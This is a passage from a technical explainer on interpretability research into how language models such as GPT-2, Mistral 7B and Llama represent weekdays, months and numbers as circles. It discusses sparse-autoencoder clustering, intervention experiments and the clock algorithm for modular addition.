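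The ranks show that the indices match visual judgment, but they are weaker evidence that the indices alone could have found the circles. Engels and colleagues report on their conference poster that their "manually identified clusters score highly", so people had already picked out these clusters for the kind of shape the indices reward. The ranks also depend on how the indices are combined. In an alternative ranking, the days came 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th. Someone working down that list would have had to inspect more than a hundred clusters to find all three, which is still far fewer than 500.

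Eight clusters scored higher than the one for the days of the week. When Engels and colleagues coloured the points of the top clusters by the token that produced them, every cluster showed a clear pattern, but this does not reveal what the shapes represent. They also coloured the points by the token that came next. Earlier work had found that the activation vectors of small transformers can encode probabilities about the hidden state of the process that generates the text. A model that does this might arrange its points by what is likely to follow. Two clusters, one for the word "such" and one for the letter "B", showed some grouping by next token that the current token did not explain, which Engels and colleagues took as possible support for the idea.

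### The search in Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues had no suitable SAEs for Mistral 7B, so they trained their own for layers 8, 16 and 24 of the model's 32, on more than a billion tokens. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, 16 for every dimension of the residual stream, and about 1,000 of them never became active. The sparsity penalty was the sum of the square roots of the activations rather than the sum of the activations, which more strongly discourages spreading activation across several latents. A single activation of 1 still has a penalty of 1, but two activations of 0.5 have a total penalty of 1.41 instead of 1.

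Spectral clustering proved difficult with so many latents, since a table of all their similarities has more than four billion entries. For the layer 8 SAE, Engels and colleagues used a simpler method:

1. Link each latent to the two others whose decoder vectors are most similar to its own.
2. Treat every link as running both ways.
3. Delete any link between latents whose cosine similarity is below 0.5.
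4. Count as one cluster all the latents that a chain of links connects.

This method suits circles because each latent on an evenly spaced ring has its two nearest neighbours on either side, so the links run all the way round. If seven decoder vectors formed a flat ring centred on the origin, neighbours would have a cosine similarity of 0.62, and their links would be kept. The vectors furthest apart would have a similarity of −0.90 but would still be in the same cluster. The method also does not need the number of clusters to be set in advance, and a latent with no close neighbours can stay on its own.

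The clustering search in Mistral 7B produced about 2,700 clusters, with between 2 and 1,000 latents each. Engels and colleagues plotted and inspected about 2,000 of them, and each plot took up to 20 minutes to compute. The days of the week and the months of the year again formed circles, but no other cluster was both obviously interesting and clearly irreducible. The years, which had seemed to form a circle in GPT-2, did not appear.

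In the Mistral circles, but not the GPT-2 circles, tokens for "weekend" were between Saturday and Sunday, and tokens for the seasons were among the months, with "winter" between December and January. So the circle of days can also include related words in sensible positions. This does not necessarily mean that the model represents time as a continuous quantity. "Weekend" occurs in many of the same contexts as both "Saturday" and "Sunday", and a simple blend of the vectors for those two days would also lie between them.

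Engels and colleagues tested whether the days cluster depended on their settings. They varied the number of links per latent and the threshold of 0.5, and measured how closely any new cluster matched the original. The number of links made little difference. With a very low threshold, nearly all the latents merged into a single cluster, and with a very high one, each latent formed its own cluster. The days cluster was identifiable across a range in between, which they considered reasonably stable. But the test relied on a cluster they already knew. For an unknown shape, there would be no original cluster to compare against, and a cluster with wider gaps between its latents might need a lower threshold than the days did.

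### Grouping latents by co-firing

The argument from sparsity implied that both cosine and Jaccard similarity should be useful. Cosine similarity worked, but Michaud recalled that the team also tried Jaccard similarity and that it "didn't yield interesting clusters".

A likely reason is that the month latents of an ordinary GPT-2 SAE each fired mostly on a single month, as Engels later found. Latents for March and April are then hardly ever active on the same token, so their Jaccard similarity is close to zero even though they lie next to each other on the circle. The calendar circles seem to be cases in which many latents share a plane, which is where the argument had predicted that Jaccard similarity might fail.

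Engels and colleagues suggested that a future search could still use co-firing by linking latents according to whichever of the two similarities was higher. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that two other measures of co-firing separated known groups of latents in Llama 3.1 8B where cosine similarity failed.

### Why the search found so few shapes

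Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,500 clusters and found five circles. They were unsure why there were not more, and they suggest four possible reasons across the paper and Michaud's later account.

Some shapes may have gone unrecognised. This is plausible because nobody has explained some of the high-scoring clusters, and because a flat plot shows only two components at a time. A shape that needs three or four components might look like a formless cloud in every plot.

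The clustering may also have been too weak. Both methods put each latent in at most one cluster, so a latent that contributed to two shapes would be missing from one of them. The choice of method also affects which groups are found. *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream* reduced the decoder vectors to two dimensions before clustering them, and found a group of individual years but no group for the days or months. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also clusters decoder vectors, but it groups those that fit into a shared low-dimensional subspace, so latents on opposite sides of a circle can belong to the same cluster without a chain of neighbours between them.

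A third possibility is that the models or the SAEs were too small. The search covered one layer each of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and larger models might have more such shapes.

There may also be few multidimensional features to find. Two later measurements give this some support. Dalili and Mahdavi clustered the decoder vectors of the same GPT-2 and Mistral SAEs again and counted how many principal components were needed to explain 80 per cent of the variance in each cluster with more than three latents. The median cluster had 2.18 latents per component in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral. Seven decoder vectors at the corners of a heptagon would score 3.5, and ten vectors at right angles would score 1.25. Dalili and Mahdavi interpret their result as a sign that latents often share a low-dimensional structure, but the typical cluster is much less flat than a circle, and in Mistral it is closer to a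 set of unrelated directions.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports the other measurement, of how close each latent is to its nearest neighbour. If many latents covered the same curve or surface, each should have a very close neighbour. In SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, nearest neighbours were closer than expected by chance, but only a small share of latents had an extremely close one. A circle covered by only a few latents would not show up in this measurement, because neighbours in an evenly spaced ring of seven have a cosine similarity of only 0.62.

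It is hard to decide among the four explanations because researchers know of so few shapes that a search ought to find. Engels raised this problem in the follow-up, noting that the calendar circles provide some ground truth but that there are only a few of them. Researchers can check whether a new method recovers the days and the months, but they learn little from this about how many other shapes it misses.

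## Whether models calculate with the calendar circles

A model could have circles in its activation vectors without using them. To test whether models calculate with the calendar circles, Engels and colleagues wrote two sets of prompts that require arithmetic on days and months.

The weekday prompts have the form "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Pairing each of the seven starting days with durations of one to seven days gives 49 prompts. The month prompts have the form "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is", and pairing each of the twelve starting months with durations of one to twelve months gives 144. An answer counted as correct if the model scored the right day or month higher than any other.

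| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has both circles but did no better than guessing, so a model can have a circle without being able to use it for addition. The two larger models could do the tasks, at least for months, but their accuracy was trivial when the same sums were written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

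Of Mistral 7B's 19 wrong answers about months, 17 were exactly one month too early. It also failed all seven prompts with a duration of seven days, where the correct answer is the day named in the prompt. If the model simply rotated a circle, a full turn should be no harder than any other rotation. But these failures could also come from a tendency to avoid repeating a day the model has just read.

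### Replacing the day on the circle

An intervention changes an activation vector while the model is running, to see how the output changes. Engels and colleagues intervened on the token that names the starting day or month. For weekdays, the procedure at a given layer was as follows:

1. Run all the prompts, collect the activation vectors for the day's token, and keep only their first five principal components.
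2. Train a linear probe, which here is a matrix that turns the five coordinates into two. Training brings the result as close as possible to the day's ideal position on a circle, $\text{circle}(\alpha) = (\cos\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7}, \sin\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7})$, where α runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday.
3. Choose a different day, α′, and put its ideal position in place of the original one.
4. Set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average over all the prompts, and let the model finish its run.

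In symbols, with the last term written out in full, the new vector is

$$x^* = \bar{x} + W^\top P^+\big(\text{circle}(\alpha') - P W \bar{x}\big)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average vector, $W$ holds the five principal components, $P$ is the probe, and $P^+$ is its pseudo-inverse, which converts a point on the circle back into five coordinates. The new vector contains no information about the day except the point on the circle. If the prompt asks which day is three days after Tuesday and the inserted point is the one for Saturday, a model that relies on the circle should answer "Tuesday" instead of "Friday".

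Engels and colleagues tried every possible replacement in every prompt, for a total of 294 interventions per layer for weekdays and 1,584 for months. They measured success in logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. They subtracted the logit of the answer implied by the new day or month from the logit of the original answer. A negative difference means the new answer now has the higher logit.

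They compared changing the circle with three baselines. The first replaced the whole activation vector with the vector from a prompt about the day being swapped in, which has roughly the largest effect that any change at this token could have. The second replaced only the five principal components. The third replaced the whole vector with the average, which removes the day without inserting a new one.

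In the early layers of both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, inserting a point on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole vector, especially for weekdays. The effect dropped around layers 15 to 17. By then the model has copied the day to the last token of the prompt, so a change at the day's own token is too late to affect the answer much.

The circle also usually did better than the five principal components. This advantage cannot come from extra information about the day, because the plane of the circle lies inside the space of those components. The circle probably did better because the rest of the vector was averaged out in its test but left in place in the test of the components, where traces of the original day could interfere with the new one.

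A probe can also find a circle where there isn't one. If a model stored the seven days at right angles to one another, then for any ordering of the days, their projections onto some plane would form a perfect circle in that order. Limiting the probe to five components reduces this risk but does not remove it. It therefore matters that the circles also appear without a probe, in the first two principal components of the task's activation vectors at many layers.

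Engels and colleagues then inserted points off the circle. At layer 5 of Mistral 7B, they tried 21 distances from the centre, from zero to twice the radius, at each of 100 angles, and recorded which day the model ranked highest. They concluded that the model uses the plane as a two-dimensional representation in which angle encodes the day.

This is good evidence that the model does not rely on a single direction, because position along one line cannot give an angle. But the model does not have to compute an angle to produce this result. Later layers could contain seven separate detectors, each aligned with the direction of one day, and the strongest one could determine the answer. The plane would still divide into seven wedges, and the answer would still depend only on the angle.

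### Using the plane from the clustering search

The probes in these tests came from the task's own prompts. The clustering search had already found a weekday plane at layer 8 of Mistral 7B by grouping SAE latents, with no task in mind. When Engels and colleagues projected the task's activation vectors onto that plane, the days again formed a circle, so they fitted a probe within the plane and repeated the interventions. They also tested whether probes fitted at layer 8 still worked at nearby layers. The average logit differences were:

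| Probe fitted at layer 8 | Used at layer 8 | Used at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the task's principal components | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Fitted within the clustering plane | −2.01 | −2.32 |

A difference of −2.58 means odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the new answer, and −2.01 means odds of about 7 to 1. At layer 6, the ordinary probe left the two answers about equally likely, while the probe in the clustering plane still gave odds of about 10 to 1.

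Engels and colleagues call this intriguing evidence that the SAE may be finding "more 'true' (or at least more robust)" features than the probe. Plausibly, the ordinary probe, fitted to only 49 prompts, picked up details peculiar to layer 8, whereas the SAE had to represent weekdays in all kinds of text. Either way, the plane from the clustering search affects the model's answers. The comparison covers only the weekday task in Mistral 7B, not the months or GPT-2.

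### Whether anything lies between the days

A continuous circle and a ring of seven separate points would perform equally well in all these tests. The difference matters because seven fixed points count as a mixture under the strict definition of an irreducible feature. Engels and colleagues therefore looked for points between the days. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the activation vectors for the day at layer 30. The early version of each day was shifted towards the day before, and the late version towards the day after. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

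Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt that they carry information about time. When they used clock times instead of "early" and "late", the days moved by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the days by similar amounts. Almost all of the variation between hours (99.8 per cent) lay outside the weekday plane.

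In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the vector for the day along the ring towards a neighbouring day hardly changed the hour that the model predicted. A change of the same size outside the ring, in the direction that separates late times from early ones, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

The spaces between the days also seem to be empty in ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues examined about 33,000 excerpts of web text ending in the name of a day and found that the activation vectors formed seven clusters with gaps between them. When they moved a vector around the ring in equal steps at layer 2, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. They conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven discrete states arranged in a circle than like a continuous ring.

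*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) seems to conflict with the stepped response that Gupta and colleagues found. It reports that distances along curves of this kind in activation space correlate strongly with distances in the model's behaviour. But Gupta and colleagues also saw a smoother response when they moved the vector at layer 28, close to the output. The steps may therefore be specific to the earlier layers, where the model is still computing what follows from the day.

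### The clock algorithm

Seven positions on the circle, one for each day of the week, are enough for adding whole days. The natural method is to convert the starting day and the duration into angles and add them. Small transformers trained only on modular addition can learn this method, which researchers call the *clock algorithm*.

Each day is 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees further around the circle than the one before. If Monday is day 0, Saturday is day 5, at 257.1 degrees. Adding four days, or 205.7 degrees, gives 462.9 degrees, which is 102.9 degrees past a full turn. That is the angle of day 2, Wednesday. The algorithm needs no separate step to wrap from Sunday back to Monday.

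A network has the cosines and sines of the angles instead of the angles themselves, so it has to combine them with the trigonometric identities for a sum. With $w = 2\pi/7$:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

For Saturday and four days, the first line gives $(-0.22)(-0.90) - (-0.97)(-0.43) = -0.22$, the cosine of Wednesday's angle. The network can then take the dot product of the resulting point with each day's position and output the day with the highest result.

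Every term on the right is a product of a number for the day and a number for the duration. Weighted sums cannot produce these products, so a non-linear component such as an MLP must compute them.

Engels and colleagues found signs that models might do something similar in the calendar tasks. Their interventions on separate components suggested that MLPs at the last token compute the answer, while attention mainly brings in the starting day and the duration. The answer did not form a visible circle in the leading principal components there, but when they subtracted everything that the starting day or the duration could explain on its own, the remainder at layer 25 of Mistral 7B formed a very clear circle of answers. They suggested that the model might use the clock algorithm or the "pizza" algorithm, which also works on circles.

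A circle of answers shows how the model represents the answer, but it is weak evidence for either algorithm. A model that looked up all 49 answers in a table could still represent the result on a circle.

### Numbers on a helix

There is clearer evidence of models using circles in ordinary addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right, respectively.

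Kantamneni and Tegmark first looked at how GPT-J represents single numbers after its first layer. The activation vectors partly followed a straight line, with larger numbers further along, and partly repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A period of 10 means that 3, 13 and 23 share a position on a circle, so that circle represents the last digit. A period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so the proposed form is a helix with several circles:

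$$h_a \approx C\,\big(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\big)$$

The vector on the right has nine entries, one of which, the sine for period 2, is zero for every whole number. The matrix $C$ maps this vector into the model's activation space, and linear regression finds the best $C$ for each layer.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation vector with the helix's approximation of the vector for the right number, and measured how much this raised the logit of the right answer. At the best layer, the logit rose by 8.34 with the real activation vector, 7.21 with the helix, 6.83 with the circles without the line, 6.13 with a baseline of principal components and 3.09 with a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect. The circles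 therefore account for most of the helix's effect on addition. The principal components did better than the helix on integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so the helix does not fully describe how GPT-J represents numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with the clock algorithm, in three stages:

1. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices for the two numbers to the last token.
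2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into an answer.

The evidence for the middle stage is indirect. A helix for the sum fits the outputs of those MLPs better in later layers, and the inputs to their neurons repeat with the expected periods. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that applies the trigonometric identities. They also found that the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and thought Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

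Small errors are less likely to change the answer on a circle of period 2 or 10 than on a simpler number line, because neighbouring numbers are much further apart on the circle. In GPT-J, a straight line fits the representations of the numbers up to 99 almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.997. But when Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers by adding their positions on that line, they got fewer than 20 per cent of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80 per cent. More than 70 per cent of the wrong numbers GPT-J gave were off by exactly ten, which is consistent with its using circles, since a shift of ten leaves a number at the same point on a circle of period 2 or 10.

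Both models that did well on the calendar tasks, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, also have number circles. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found a separate circle for each decimal digit in these models, and rotating a circle by five steps often changed the number accordingly. The models could therefore work out six months after August either by rotating the circle of months or by treating August as the number 8.

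### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and only then converting 14 into February. The model uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours of the day and ordinary sums.

The addition takes place on several number circles in parallel. On a circle of period $T$, the number $n$ has an angle of $360n/T$ degrees, less any full turns:

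| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Angle of the sum | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 4 |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 14 |

The circles of period 2, 5 and 10 are the clearest in the data, but together they determine only the last digit. 4 and 14 have the same positions on all three, and 4 would make the answer April. A larger circle has to separate them, and on the circle of period 20 they are opposite each other. The smaller circles are still useful because they separate neighbours. On the circle of period 20, 14 is only 18 degrees from 13 and 15, but on the circle of period 2 it is opposite both.

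The model adds months with the same circles it uses for numbers, and none of these circles has a period of 12.

### How Feucht and colleagues tested the route through 14

Feucht and colleagues first located where the model does the addition. They used distributed alignment search, which is trained to find a small subspace of the residual stream that holds one variable, such as the starting month. The method looks for a subspace where replacing that part of the vector with the same part from another prompt changes only that variable. For example, moving the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December".

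In the three calendar and clock tasks, the starting point and the duration each had such a subspace at the last token just before the MLP of layer 18, and the replacements worked in 93 to 99 per cent of cases. Just after that MLP, the success rate for replacing the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and a subspace for the answer had appeared. The MLP of layer 18 therefore does much of the combining of starting point and duration. Yet with probes like those of Engels and colleagues, a circle of answers was not reliably detectable at the last token until layers 22 to 25. At the token that names the month or day, the familiar circle was detectable throughout.

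In the most direct test, Feucht and colleagues moved answers between tasks. When they inserted the answer subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Such insertions worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without intervention. When they inserted the answer subspace from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to output 14. More than 60 per cent of insertions from the months task produced the predicted sum, counting cases where the output was exactly 100 too high, and none made the model more likely to output a month.

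This result is hard to reconcile with rotation on a circle of twelve months, where sums of 3 and 15 have the same position because both are March. In the experiment the two sums produced different numbers, so the model had not yet discarded the extra year at layer 18. The test also explains some of the model's errors, because it shows that the model can add correctly and then fail to convert the sum into a month. For example, the model answers "twenty months after October" incorrectly, but the inserted subspace could reveal the correct sum of 30.

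Feucht and colleagues then traced the addition to individual neurons. They selected the 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18 that write most strongly into the answer subspace for ordinary addition, about 0.2 per cent of that MLP. The neurons fall into groups, and each group responds with one period and writes to the number circle of the same period. The groups exist for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. To see how much the 28 neurons matter, they switched off either those neurons or all the others in the same MLP:

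| Task | Intact model | Other neurons off | The 28 neurons off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The first three rows cover durations of up to one week, one year and one day. The 28 neurons can provide nearly all of this MLP's contribution, but the model still performs well above chance without them, so other components must also help.

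The structure of these neurons suggests how the model might compute the products that the clock algorithm needs. Llama has a gated MLP, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a smooth function, and multiplies the results. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum depends mainly on the starting point and the other mainly on the duration. In one neuron, for instance, the first sum responds to hours that are multiples of five, and the second to durations that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by five. Each neuron contributes only part of the answer by adding a vector in its circle's plane, and the vectors for one period sum to one that points at roughly the right angle.

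### Weak points in the evidence

The steering experiment is the least convincing part of the case. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the number circles on ordinary sums and then used them in the calendar tasks to change the sum the model had computed. If the model had computed 7 for "four months after March", setting the circles to 6 should make it answer "June" instead of "July". This worked on average, but only when they made the circles ten times their natural size. Results also varied between prompts, with steering mostly failing for "three months after January" and working well for "seven months after January".

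Such a large change could push the model into a state it never reaches by itself. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the team works, says in a footnote that this makes the story "compelling, but incomplete". The experiments that moved answers between tasks do not have this problem, because they inserted values the model had produced itself.

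The circles with larger periods are also poorly understood. For months, the answer subspace overlapped significantly with the number circles only for periods up to 10, although 4 and 14 have the same positions on those circles. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their selection missed some neurons with large periods. With only the 28 neurons left on, most of the new errors in ordinary addition came from sums of two large numbers.

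The numbering is less clear for weekdays than for months. Everyone counts August as the eighth month, but the week can start on Sunday or Monday, and Llama does not seem to use either numbering. Feucht and colleagues had to count Monday as 5 to predict the results of moving answers between tasks, but steering gave the most consistent results when they counted Saturday as 0. They call this "messy" and do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days. They are confident only that the same neurons matter, because switching them off reduced accuracy on weekdays from 92 to 41 per cent.

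The study also did not examine how the model converts 14 into February, and it covered only addition in one model. Models might use a different method for subtraction questions such as "what month is four months before July?"

### What survives of the 2024 claim

Engels and colleagues wrote that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in the two calendar tasks. Their interventions support the narrower claim that, in the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the position on the circle is enough to convey to the rest of the model which day or month the question is about. A one-dimensional feature could not convey this in the same way. GPT-2 cannot do the tasks, so it provides no support even for the narrower claim.

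The interventions do not show that the models add by rotating the circle. Suppose a model reads August's position on the circle, converts it into 8, adds 6 and converts 14 into February. If an experimenter moves the position from August to May, the model will read 5, compute 11 and answer "November", which is the change that Engels and colleagues counted as a success. They changed the month at its own token, before the model had combined it with the duration. The addition that Feucht and colleagues found happens later, at the last token, so the two sets of results are compatible. The circle of answers that Engels and colleagues found at layer 25 could also come from converting a number back into a day.

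However, Feucht and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B, and the other two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, may work differently. If a model first computes an ordinary sum, it should make more mistakes on questions that run past December, because they need an extra step. Llama 3.1 8B fits this pattern. For durations of up to a year, it correctly answered all 66 questions that stay within the calendar year but only 52 of the 78 that run past December. Mistral 7B, with the prompts that Engels and colleagues used, got 60 of the 66 and 65 of the 78 right, a much smaller gap. Llama 3 8B missed only one question in all. The two studies worded their questions differently, so this comparison is not conclusive, but it is a reason not to assume that all three models use the same method.

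Llama 3.1 8B therefore uses the calendar circle to represent the input and probably the output, but it does the addition in between with a set of number circles. It is still unknown whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the calendar circle for the addition itself. Repeating the experiment that moved answers between tasks could settle this. If moving the answer to "six months after August" into an unrelated sum changed the result to 14, as in Llama 3.1 8B, these models would be adding numbers, whereas a result of 2 would suggest that they had already gone round the circle of months.

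## How a dictionary divides a circle among its latents

The clustering search could find the calendar circles because the SAEs had spread each circle over several latents. Both the dictionary and the language model affect how many latents share a circle and which part of it each latent covers.

In dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2, the number of weekday latents grows with dictionary size. The smallest dictionary, with 768 latents, has only one weekday latent, which is strongly active on every day of the week. The largest, with 98,304 latents, has ten, of which seven respond to a single day each and three respond to all the days. The months follow the same pattern. Researchers call this *feature splitting*, where several specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one general latent in a smaller one.

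The single weekday latent in the smallest dictionary has a decoder vector close to the average of the other weekday latents. This fits the idealised cone described earlier. One direction cannot represent positions around a circle, so a single latent does best by pointing along the cone's axis. The reconstruction then shows that the token is a weekday but not which one, while seven latents are enough to recover the circle.

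Splitting seems to stop at one latent per day. The largest dictionary is 128 times the size of the smallest, yet it does not divide Monday any further. Llama 3.1 8B represents the days as seven clumps with gaps between them. If GPT-2 does the same, a latent pointing into a gap would have almost nothing to reconstruct, which may explain why splitting stops there.

### A timeline among the year latents

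Years split less neatly. Only the largest dictionaries have more than a few latents for single years. Most year latents respond to a range of years, or to a pattern such as the beginnings and ends of decades.

PCA on the single-year latents alone works only for a few years of the twenty-first century. When the latents for ranges of years are included, they all lie along a curve in calendar order. A latent's distance from the centre roughly reflects how specific it is to one date, and its angle tracks the date itself. Latents that don't represent calendar years follow the same angular order. One for Saddam Hussein comes before those for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, which come before one for Donald Trump.

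The order is only roughly chronological, with "medieval" and "fascism" at about the same date and "knight" much earlier. The plotted labels also come only from latents that a person could associate with a period, so the full set may look less orderly. Still, the timeline appears only after someone groups the right latents. No single latent matches it, and neither does any principal component of the whole decoder matrix.

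The automatic grouping mentioned earlier recovered the single-year latents but not the weekdays or months. It used UMAP, which maps high-dimensional points onto a plane while trying to keep neighbours together, and then HDBSCAN, which groups points where they are dense. The principal components of the recovered years looked much like those of a hand-picked set, but most of the other clusters had no clear meaning. The method may have missed the weekdays and months because seven or twelve latents make a very small group in a dictionary of 49,152. The researchers had also spent little time refining the method.

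### Whether large dictionaries waste latents on curves

If an SAE can always lower its loss by dividing a curve more finely, a larger dictionary might keep adding latents to familiar curves and never reach rarer features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* treats this as a problem of allocation. Suppose feature $i$ occurs on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the SAE's loss on that feature when it has $n_i$ latents for it. Training then amounts to dividing $N$ latents among the features so as to minimise

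$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

This assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that the features occupy orthogonal subspaces. Neither is quite true of real dictionaries.

For a feature that is simply on or off, one latent removes nearly all the loss and a second adds nothing. If every feature were like this, $N$ latents would cover the $N$ most common features. In experiments with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle, however, the latents in each larger SAE covered narrower arcs, and the loss was slightly lower. Covering a manifold with many latents, each active on one region, is called *tiling*.

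Suppose the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature represented by $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. The danger then depends on whether $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$. If it is, the number of features covered grows in proportion to the dictionary size $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so an ever smaller share of the latents goes to new features. In one simulation, where the most common feature was a manifold with a slowly falling loss and all the others were on or off, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

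A short calculation (not in the paper) shows that a single circle is unlikely to take up many latents. With $n$ evenly spaced latents, the average sum of activations exceeds its minimum by about $3.3/n^2$, so the avoidable loss falls with an exponent of 2. With λ at 0.1, a 25th latent on the circle lowers the loss only as much as a latent for an on-or-off feature about 20,000 times rarer than the circle. Spheres in many dimensions are more likely to take up many latents. For spheres in six to eight dimensions, the paper measured an exponent β of only about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents.

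Nobody knows the true α. The paper suggests 0.5 to 0.7, based on how steeply firing rates fall across the latents of two dictionaries for Google's Gemma models. But under the paper's formula the slope should equal −(1 + α), so the measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 would make α negative, and the problem would not arise. Firing rates are also a poor guide to feature frequencies, because splitting changes them.

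The most reassuring result is that the SAEs stopped tiling rings and spheres when the points varied in strength, meaning their distance from the origin. The loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, or four for a ring.

The encoder probably explains this. A latent is active when a weighted sum of the vector's entries exceeds a threshold. On a circle of fixed radius, a high threshold limits the latent to a narrow arc. If the radius varies, a vector of length 2 pointing 60 degrees away from the latent's direction gives the same sum as a vector of length 1 pointing along it, so no threshold can select the same narrow arc at every radius.

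Calendar features vary in strength too, yet GPT-2's dictionaries do have latents for single days. The difference may be that the calendar circles are off-centre. In the idealised cone, all the points share a direction, and the encoder can give that direction a negative weight. For a token of strength $s$ at angle θ, a latent aimed at θ₀ can then compute

$$s\,\big(\cos(\theta - \theta_0) - 0.8\big)$$

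This is positive only within 37 degrees of θ₀, however large or small $s$ is. Neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart, so the latent responds to only one day. Variation in strength may therefore prevent tiling for shapes centred on the origin but not for shapes like the calendar circles.

The paper leaves open whether real SAEs waste many latents in this way, but one of its observations hints at failed tiling. In a Gemma dictionary of about 262,000 latents, whenever a latent had an almost identical neighbour, that neighbour was dead, meaning it never became active on 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents in these pairs responded to single digits or letters.

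### Three ways to cover a circle

Bhalla and colleagues studied what SAEs do with curved features in general. They start from a model of activation vectors that they call an *additive mixture of manifolds*:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Each $m_i$ is a point on a manifold, $f_i$ places that manifold in activation space, and $S$ is the small set of manifolds active on the current token. This model resembles the multidimensional superposition hypothesis, with the added claim that each feature's values lie on a smooth curve or surface within its subspace. If every manifold is a ray, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues treat the model as a working assumption and do not claim that networks satisfy it exactly.

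A circle is one-dimensional in the sense that a single angle identifies any point on it, but it takes two directions to contain it. The number of directions determines how many latents an SAE needs to reconstruct the whole circle.

In *compact capture*, the same small group of latents is active for every point on the manifold and spans its subspace. On a circle, two latents at right angles could do this, with one activation following the cosine of the angle and the other the sine. Neither latent would mean anything by itself. The decoder's constant would have to shift the origin, as in the toy SAE with two latents, so an SAE that also represents many other features would more realistically need four.

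In *shattering*, each latent covers its own arc, and the arcs hardly overlap. GPT-2's seven single-day latents nearly fit this pattern. Shattering suits seven separate points, but it needs many latents to cover a continuous circle accurately. If only one latent is active at a time, the worst error with $N$ latents is $\sin(180°/N)$ times the radius. This is 43 per cent of the radius for 7 latents and 13 per cent for 24, and reducing it to 1 per cent takes 314. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version: when fewer latents may be active than the feature has dimensions, the number of latents required grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks.

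In *dilution*, many latents cover the circle and several are active at each point, but no small group covers all of it. Suppose 24 latents point in directions 15 degrees apart, and each is active within 45 degrees of its direction. Six latents are then active at any point, and moving 15 degrees around the circle switches one off and another on. Neighbouring latents are nearly always active together, and latents on opposite sides never are. The ten weekday latents in GPT-2's largest dictionary are a mild case of dilution, because three general latents overlap with the seven specific ones.

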